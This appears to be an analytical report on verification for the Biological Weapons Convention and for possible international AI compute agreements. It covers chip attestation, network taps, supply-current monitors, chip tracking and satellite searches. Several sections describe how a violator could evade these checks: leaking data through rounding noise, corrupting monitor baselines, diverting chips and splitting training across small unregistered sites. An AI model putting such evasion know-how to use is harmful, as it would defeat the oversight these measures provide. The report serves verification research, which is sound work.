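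Members agree that the new group should exist but have argued over what it may discuss. In February the United States wanted to confine verification to the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy existing ones. Others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include the promise to share biological technology for peaceful use. In August American delegates also questioned the words "legally-binding". On the last day of that session the Netherlands proposed that the group discuss banned activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The meeting accepted this, according to a United Nations transcript.

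CBW Events reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, but every paragraph remains provisional until they adopt the whole. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export controls as among the hardest remaining disputes. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process could implode. The group's final session opened on 7 December with a path towards verification still under discussion (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Even if delegates adopt the report that week, they will have agreed only to negotiate about verification, and inspections would still be years away.

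The American initiative has produced even less. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia, usually an obstacle in these talks, called the idea brilliant. But *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, found no document explaining it. In December 2025 the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual forms, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. No public design or trial seems to have followed.

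AI could help analysts search publications, trade data and declarations for contradictions. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to. If violations are rare, even an accurate program would flag mostly innocent laboratories. Suppose 10,000 laboratories could do weapons work and five are doing it. A program that flags 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and only 1 per cent of the innocent ones would produce about 104 suspects, of which four or five would be guilty. Inspectors would then have to visit the suspects and judge what each laboratory was for, and the treaty gives nobody the right to do that.

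### What each method can detect

Governments want to find secret state programmes, dangerous experiments and outbreaks, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. The table roughly compares the main options.

| Method | Secret state programme | Risky experiment | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and visits | Weak alone; stronger after a tip | Some, at declared laboratories | Little |
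| Screening of DNA orders | Little | Some, if the laboratory orders recognisable DNA | None |
| Laboratory oversight | None if the government is the violator | Good, if researchers report their work | Some, through accident reports |
| Wastewater and genomic surveillance | None unless something escapes or somebody uses it | None unless something escapes | Good |
| Publication and procurement analysis | Sometimes good, as in Iraq | Some, often after the work is done | Little |
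| Whistleblowers | Good for large programmes, but slow | Good where staff can speak safely | Some, if officials hide cases |

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening and laboratory regulation as prevention, separate from detecting an outbreak and attributing it to a culprit. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This can stop an individual or a small group, but a government can make its own DNA or start from microbes it already has. Screening is voluntary in most countries, so companies that screen may lose business to those that don't.

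Lists of known dangers become less useful as researchers learn to design organisms. Lewis reports that in August 2026 American researchers used AI to design new, harmless viruses that attack bacteria. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate. Screeners therefore also need tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, though such tools will make more mistakes than a comparison with a list.

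Oversight of high-risk research, such as experiments that might make a virus spread more easily, mostly means that a committee reviews each experiment before it starts. The committee can ask for changes or refuse permission, but it relies on scientists to describe their plans honestly. In the United States, the main rules apply through federal funding, which leaves gaps for privately funded work. Committee review also offers other countries little reassurance, because a government running a secret weapons programme would control its own reviewers.

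Approved laboratories can be a source of danger too. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Doctors recognised the first case within days, but the FBI took almost seven years to name a culprit. It blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

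Surveillance of sewage and patients' samples can give earlier warning of an outbreak, and improving it could save many lives. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered children extra vaccine although no case of paralysis had appeared in the city. Genetic sequencing can show how a microbe is related to known strains. But governments can learn little from such surveillance about who is keeping the treaty. A weapon in storage infects nobody, so surveillance cannot show that a state has no weapons. Finding an outbreak also does not establish its cause. Trump blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments", while others think the virus passed to humans from animals, and after years of sequencing people still disagree.

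The best evidence of state biological weapons programmes has come from insiders and purchasing records. A treaty could protect scientists who report violations, as some people propose for employees of AI companies, but not while they are still within reach of the government concerned. Analysts who track purchases need suppliers and exporting countries to share their records. When either source raises a specific suspicion, inspectors need the right to follow it up quickly. The UN secretary-general can already send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but they need the host country's permission to enter, and their mandate covers only the use of weapons, so they could not inspect a suspected factory. Of the items in the new working group's draft mandate, investigations of alleged violations would do most to fill this gap.

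## Checking what declared AI data centres are doing

No treaty yet sets limits on AI that inspectors could check, though governments and companies discussed the subject a good deal in 2026. This differs from biological weapons, which have a treaty but no inspectors.

### Where diplomacy stands

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they established a dialogue. It is meant to share testing methods and create a channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,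 2026). The Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The September summit still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on their agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He described no way of checking this, and it would be hard to check because an officer who approves everything the software recommends leaves much the same record as one who considers each case. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper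 innovation.

In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier (Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo interprets this as a call for verification technology, though it has an interest in the matter because it supplies equipment for verification research.

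In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither initiative has yet produced a limit that governments can check each other against.

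### What an agreement might need checked

If governments did agree on limits, the operator of a data centre might have to back up claims such as these:

- The chips are only running inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, and are not training anything.
- The model now in service is the same one that passed its safety tests.
- A training run used the stated code and data, and no more than the stated number of operations.

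*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks that match correctness and completeness. For correctness, inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules. For completeness, they have to confirm that the known data centres did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. Finding hidden sites requires different methods, which the next section covers.

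For these tasks Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three technical and three based on people.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed record of what each chip loaded | Some features, in chips already on sale | Chip designs that rival states would both trust |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, or in and out of the building | Commercial components and published designs | A tested device, and software to analyse what it records |
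| Power and other physical sensors | The electricity that the chips use | Site meters; laboratory trials on single chips | Trials on large clusters; tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Schemes in other fields, such as finance | Protection from the employee's own government |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare | A right to interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A reliable way to detect lies |
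| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | Agencies that already do such work | Evidence that other governments can check |

Nobody has publicly tested the technical layers against a state that was trying hard to deceive them. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could evade these layers until research advances substantially, and they list pilot programmes among the remaining work. The closest things to pilots are voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable now, but they cover only one provider at a time and leave out companies that own their chips.

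Several imperfect layers can together detect violations reliably if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 95 per cent. But sensors and taps cannot record work on equipment that inspectors do not know about. If only the three layers based on people could detect a violation at a hidden site, the chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent. It would fall further if one mistake, such as trusting a compromised supplier, disabled several layers at once.

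### Records signed by the chip

The chip-based method is called attestation, and it depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. An inspector can therefore keep the hash of a secret model without learning anything useful about the model.

In one possible check, the developer registers the hashes of its program and model with the inspectors. When a chip starts, its security hardware calculates the hash of whatever it loads. It adds a random number that the inspectors have just sent, then signs the message with a secret key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. The inspectors check the signature with a matching public key. The random number proves that the message is not a copy of an old one. If the hashes match, the chip loaded the registered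 software.

This could support all three of the operator's claims. To show that only inference is running, the operator would register a program that cannot train a model, and inspectors or trusted software would examine the program first. To show that the model in service passed its tests, the testers would record the hash of the model they examined, and the chips serving customers would report the hash of the model they are running. For a training run, the chips would log the hashes of the code, the data, and the model at the start and finish.

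All of this assumes that the chip's security hardware works as claimed and that nobody has copied its key. The United States and China would each hesitate to trust signatures from the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of ways to check chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory, so the owner might have to replace the chip.

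An agreement with a compute threshold would also need a count of operations. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that could provide one. However, they were built to help engineers find faults, and ordinary control software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined violator. Other engineers have proposed sealed processors that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip, or thousands of small security blocks that would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. Some of these designs would also stop a chip when its allowance ran out, which would give whoever issued the allowances power over the chip's owner.

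Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work started at the end of 2026, the counters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari argues that the counters need not be impossible to break into, as long as they show when someone has done so. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

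### Taps and repeated work

Inspectors who do not trust the chips can record the data travelling between chips and repeat some of the computation elsewhere. A network tap copies the data on a cable. The operator keeps the full copy, and the inspectors receive only timestamped hashes of it. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, then run the declared model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

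As with containers of nuclear material, the number of records they need to check depends on the share that are false, not on how busy the data centre is. If a fraction p of the records are false, k random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting if one record in a thousand were false. If only one record in a million were false, the chance would fall to 0.3 per cent, and inspectors would need about three million checks to reach 95 per cent.

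Inspectors can check training in a similar way. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and the facility can start from one copy, repeat the stated steps, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stages and inspectors have 20 of them repeated at random, using about 2 per cent of the original computation. The inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of catching a developer that had misreported a tenth of the stages, but only a 2 per cent chance if it had misreported just one. A match also proves only that the stated code and data produce the stated model. Somebody still has to judge whether that code and data obey the rules, and Baker and colleagues list detecting deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem.

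Repeated calculations don't always match exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next word that a model produces. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would prevent this. Many systems can already do so when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does it for a large commercial model. But the operator has to log all those details, and the inspectors need identical chips or an accurate simulation of them.

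### A recorder without a shared processor

Both sides also need to trust the tap, because the operator could supply one that omits something and the inspectors could supply one that steals secrets. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design in which each side supplies its own processors and watches what the other side's processors do.

The watching depends on optical splitters. A splitter is a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre into two copies. It has no software for anyone to tamper with, and either side can test it. The device would sit between the data centre's chips and the outside world, and data would pass through it in these steps:

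1. A cleaning stage rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as unused address fields, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. A processor calculates hashes of the remaining content and sends only those to the inspectors.
3. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them.
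4. Other splitters let the inspectors confirm that the cleaning stage followed the rules and that nobody altered the hashes on the way.

The cleaning stage needs random numbers that neither side controls, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side picks a number and commits to it, which keeps the number hidden from the other side but prevents any later change. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them by writing 1 wherever their binary digits differ and 0 wherever they agree. If the operator chose 0110 and the inspectors chose 1010, the result is 1100. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot predict or steer the result.

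Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built similar cleaning devices that run at full speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

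A bigger limitation is that the device monitors only the cables that pass through it. Inspectors would need other ways to check that the building had no other connection, including radio, and that nobody carried data out. The device is meant to keep the operator from getting the results of a forbidden calculation out of the data centre, but it does not prevent the calculation itself, and a very short result might still get out. Taps on the links between the chips would give more direct evidence, but engineers would have to install and protect many more of them.

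### Adding up the work

Even if every sampled record is accurate, the chips may have done work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors can look for this with a balance much like the one they use for nuclear material. They estimate how much work the chips could have done in a month, subtract the declared work they have checked, and examine what is left.

At the processing rate used in Parshall's estimates, 10,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If inspectors can account for the work only to within 5 per cent, about 10^24 operations a month could go unexplained, which equals the largest training run allowed by MIRI's draft agreement. With an error of 1 per cent, an operator would need about five months to accumulate that many. A small percentage error can therefore hide a serious violation, as it can at a large reprocessing plant.

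Measuring electricity use can narrow the uncertainty, because a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. Ansari rates whole-site power meters as ready for rough estimates. They can show that a site's chips are busy, but not whether they are training AI, because a climate simulation may draw as much power. Programs given additional data on network traffic and memory use have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative customers' machines. Researchers have begun to measure individual chips in much finer detail to detect training that an operator is trying to hide.

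### The supply-current experiment

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether the current flowing into a chip could expose hidden training. In two earlier experiments, programs that had learned from examples recognised training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent for some disguised training they had not seen. Kimpson instead taught a program what permitted work looks like and had it flag everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating.

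Kimpson used a sensor clamped around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip to record 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 readings a second. The recordings covered the chip while it was idle, running inference or training, including training disguised in five ways. A monitoring program divided them into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from permitted work. To reduce false alarms, the program raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows differed too much.

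The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training windows. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as detections too. All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise, so they are weaker evidence about the other four kinds.

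The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips with independent monitors would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, far more than inspectors could investigate one by one. But this estimate is based on a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, the true rate for 1,000 chips could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 15,000 a day.

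That single alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for most of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted inference, but the test included only about 28 minutes of it, too little to rule out six alarms an hour on each chip. Inspectors would need to test many more hours of ordinary commercial work to measure the false-alarm rate during that work, which is the rate that matters most.

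Inspectors might make fewer visits if they responded only when at least ten chips raised alarms together, since a large training run uses hundreds or thousands at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, then at the measured rate an average of about 0.3 chips out of 1,000 would be giving a false alarm at any moment, and ten would almost never do so at the same time. This works only if the false alarms are independent, and a software update could make every chip behave unusually at once. The rule would also miss training on fewer than ten chips.

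### Honest baselines

Kimpson's monitor can identify permitted work only if someone has accurately recorded it beforehand. When the baseline contained only text generation, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of permitted idle time. Inspectors would quickly notice and correct this problem.

A baseline can also fail without warning. In another test, Kimpson fitted the program to recordings of text generation alone, but set its alarm level using recordings of idle time as well. The idle recordings differed so much from text generation that they pushed the alarm level too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Including training in the baseline recordings can have the same effect. The recordings have to come from the operator's own chips, so the operator has both a motive and an opportunity to corrupt them.

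Inspectors therefore need to control the recording sessions and make sure only permitted work is running. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a short baseline from one day flagged 29 per cent of ordinary inference on other days. Afterwards they can run known training on the chip to check whether the monitor detects it. The working monitor flagged all such training, while the one with the wrong alarm level flagged 0.17 per cent. This test exposes a monitor that fails completely, but one that passes may still miss training that more closely resembles permitted work.

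Even a correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor raised the alarm almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An agreement that used it would have to require operators to declare every kind of work, and a company that serves many models to many customers would need a large library of baselines. Kimpson used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and did not test an operator who studied the monitor and then adjusted the disguise. The experiment is good evidence that the current contains useful information, but it provides little evidence yet about whether the monitor would work in a state's data centre with 100,000 chips.

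### Staff and spies

People who work in a data centre may know things that no sensor records, such as why a run took place. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can draw on this knowledge without new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie.

A treaty could give staff a confidential way to report only violations, which would limit the risk to company secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and a promise of asylum for the whistleblower's family. The model for the rewards is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A penalty on a company can fund such a reward, but a government that breaks a treaty may never pay a penalty, so the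 other parties would probably have to fund the reward.

Technical records can make an employee's report more useful and protect the employee who made it. If an employee says that a certain cluster trained a forbidden model in March, inspectors can include that cluster's March records in their next random sample, and the operator would not know that anyone had talked. Without such records, inspectors would have to ask direct questions that might reveal their source.

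Inspectors can interview several engineers separately about the same training run and compare their answers with each other and with the logs. Scher suggests that an official from the engineer's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. This would protect the engineer from foreign pressure, but few people would report their government's violation in front of one of its officials. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them.

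Intelligence agencies can gather information without the other side's consent, and they may be the best source on activity outside declared sites. But other countries may have no way to check an agency's claims, as the accusation of a Chinese nuclear test showed.

### Limits on research

Some proposals would restrict research as well as computing power, to slow the gains in efficiency that weaken compute thresholds. Research is much harder to monitor than a large training run. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft requires registration only above the equivalent of 16 H100s, so these experiments could have taken place on equipment exempt from registration. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

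But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important techniques are fully useful only at scale. A secret research group would therefore eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas and use them. If inspectors monitored all the big clusters, they could require developers to submit their training code and compare its methods with those known before the agreement. An unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research, even if the original experiments had gone unnoticed. These checks would not help if the group had a large hidden data centre.

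Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance with research restrictions. Whistleblowers and intelligence work are the most promising for secret projects. For known AI companies, Scher favours automated checks, in which an AI system reads the company's code and experiment records and shows inspectors only the suspicious parts. Inspectors would still have to check that the system received all the code and records and that nobody had tricked it. Companies could also register research plans in advance, or accept resident auditors like those at every American nuclear power plant. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared computing power and methods cannot explain. A surprising result would justify questions but would not prove a violation, because nobody can accurately predict a model's abilities from the computing power and methods used to build it.

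The people who can advance the most capable models probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on. Scher guesses that if governments made the research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, since most researchers and investors obey the law. But that guess is about total effort, and a ban would not deter a government that secretly ordered the work itself.

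Automating research could remove the advantage of watching a small group of experts. A secret project now needs both specialists and chips. Once AI systems can do the research, it will need mainly chips, and fewer people will know enough to report it. Inspectors could monitor the requests that researchers send to AI systems at declared data centres, but this would not cover a capable model running on a small unregistered cluster.

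Research restrictions also require a definition of forbidden research, which Scher leaves open. Inspectors can count operations to check a limit of 10^24, but to enforce a ban on work that improves general AI abilities, they would have to judge an experiment's purpose and where it might lead, much as biological inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a vaccine laboratory. A more efficient training method could help a hospital build a small diagnostic model and a company build a prohibited one. A narrower rule, banning listed techniques from large training runs, would be easier to check but would not cover most small experiments.

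## Searching for hidden AI chips and data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten split the search for hidden compute, meaning chips or data centres that a party has not declared, into two tasks: keeping newly made chips from leaving the tracked supply, and finding chips already outside it. If the first task succeeded completely, inspectors would need to do the second only once, at the start of the agreement. After that, the hidden stock could not grow and would slowly become outdated.

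### Following new chips from the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that kind of memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that the parties block transfers of chips and chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement, and shut any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think these measures would be technically sufficient today, though they do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles.

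Inspectors can count chips as they leave a factory, but many chips fail their tests, and a dishonest factory could record good ones as scrap. If a factory made a million chips a year and inspectors knew the number of rejects only to within 1 per cent of output, it could divert 10,000 working chips a year undetected. Inspectors would need to watch the rejects being destroyed, and could compare the factory's output with the amount of memory delivered to it.

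TSMC's records do not cover the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China, so foreign inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Secret factories for the most advanced chips are unlikely for now, because they are too large and complex to hide.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than trying to find secret data centres. Once the chips are installed, inspectors with access to the building can count them and set up cameras to check that they stay there. A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering coded messages from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. Like a chip's signed records, this works only if nobody has copied the chip's secret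 key. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that engineers cannot add this ability to many of the chips already in use, so this gap in tracking will last until those chips are taken out of use.

### Lessons from chip smuggling

American export controls are a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

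Epoch AI, a research group, reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in cases alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. It also multiplied the number of illicit sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only modest support for the figure, because both depend on guesses. For example, Epoch AI assumes that the known cases make up between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversion. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 3 million at 10 per cent and 375,000 at 80 per cent.

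One of the largest alleged smuggling cases was found through something like a material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may include ties to China, so the buyer's name in a sales record may reveal little about who controls the chips.

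C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. In a single case, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, almost 200 times as much. American officials have also hidden location trackers in shipments they consider likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described by Gizmodo.

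Tracking might work better under a treaty. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and the Chinese government has no reason to enforce American law. A treaty would oblige both governments to stop the trade, which would make smuggling much harder for private groups. It would help less if either government were secretly buying the chips.

### What the chip accounts leave out

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives this total in H100-equivalents, a measure of processing power, so the number of physical chips may differ. Of these, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

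Many of the 4.5 million belong to ordinary businesses that public researchers have not matched to particular chips, so the figure is not an estimate of hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of them and leave about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

That limit is not very reliable. The total is an estimate, and an error of 5 per cent would add or remove another million. A company may also have sold or moved chips that the accounts still assign to it, as may have happened at Megaspeed. If a government is breaking the agreement, knowing that one of its own companies owns the chips offers little reassurance.

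Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the stock, or some 3 million H100-equivalents, although it looked only for large ones. Under a treaty, owners would have to declare the rest, and inspectors could compare those declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. Companies would then have to explain any chips they had bought but could not show to inspectors.

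### What satellites can find

Data centres give off a lot of heat, so analysts look for their cooling equipment in satellite images. This equipment is less distinctive at smaller sites. The last column of the table uses the processing rate from Parshall's estimates.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 15 days |
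| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | 5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 4 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious.

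Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents largely on this test and acknowledge that a single analysis is weak evidence. Because the test included only four sites below 10 MW, the program's true success rate at that scale could be as high as about 50 per cent. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers do.

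False alarms are also a problem, even at a low rate. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 5,900 suspects. Electricity records could narrow the list, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, use large amounts of power day and night.

These results apply to operators who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately concealed it, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, in about five months. They did not test this conclusion and describe concealment as under-investigated, so the range is best treated as a warning.

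Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the other side's airspace, and getting power records requires the cooperation of its utility companies. This dependence on the other side is one reason for intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, as IFP, an American think tank, recommends.

### Splitting a training run among many sites

Companies normally train a large model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data. After each batch of training examples, every chip contributes to an update of the model, and modern data centres have connections of 400 gigabits a second or more to handle this traffic.

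Distributed training reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes, average them, and continue training from the result. Rahman estimates that this can work over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a computer simulation to estimate what a developer could do in two years using only sites too small to need registration under MIRI's draft:

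| Total training compute | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

Training efficiency falls steeply because the copies of the model drift apart between updates, and averaging many different copies wastes part of the work. Each site's limited memory also restricts the size of the model, so the developer ends up training a small model for far too long. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model no better than one an efficient data centre could train with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore break a compute limit this way and still get a much weaker model than the limit was meant to prevent.

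Nobody has done distributed training at the scale of Rahman's larger examples. The largest published distributed run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of even the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller models. He is confident that distributed training can pass the proposed thresholds but much less sure of the exact numbers above 10^26 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise secretly.

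The trend still favours the evader. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, within a decade inspectors could be unable to detect frontier training runs by their physical size. A developer might also split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough to report it, much as money launderers break a large payment into small ones.

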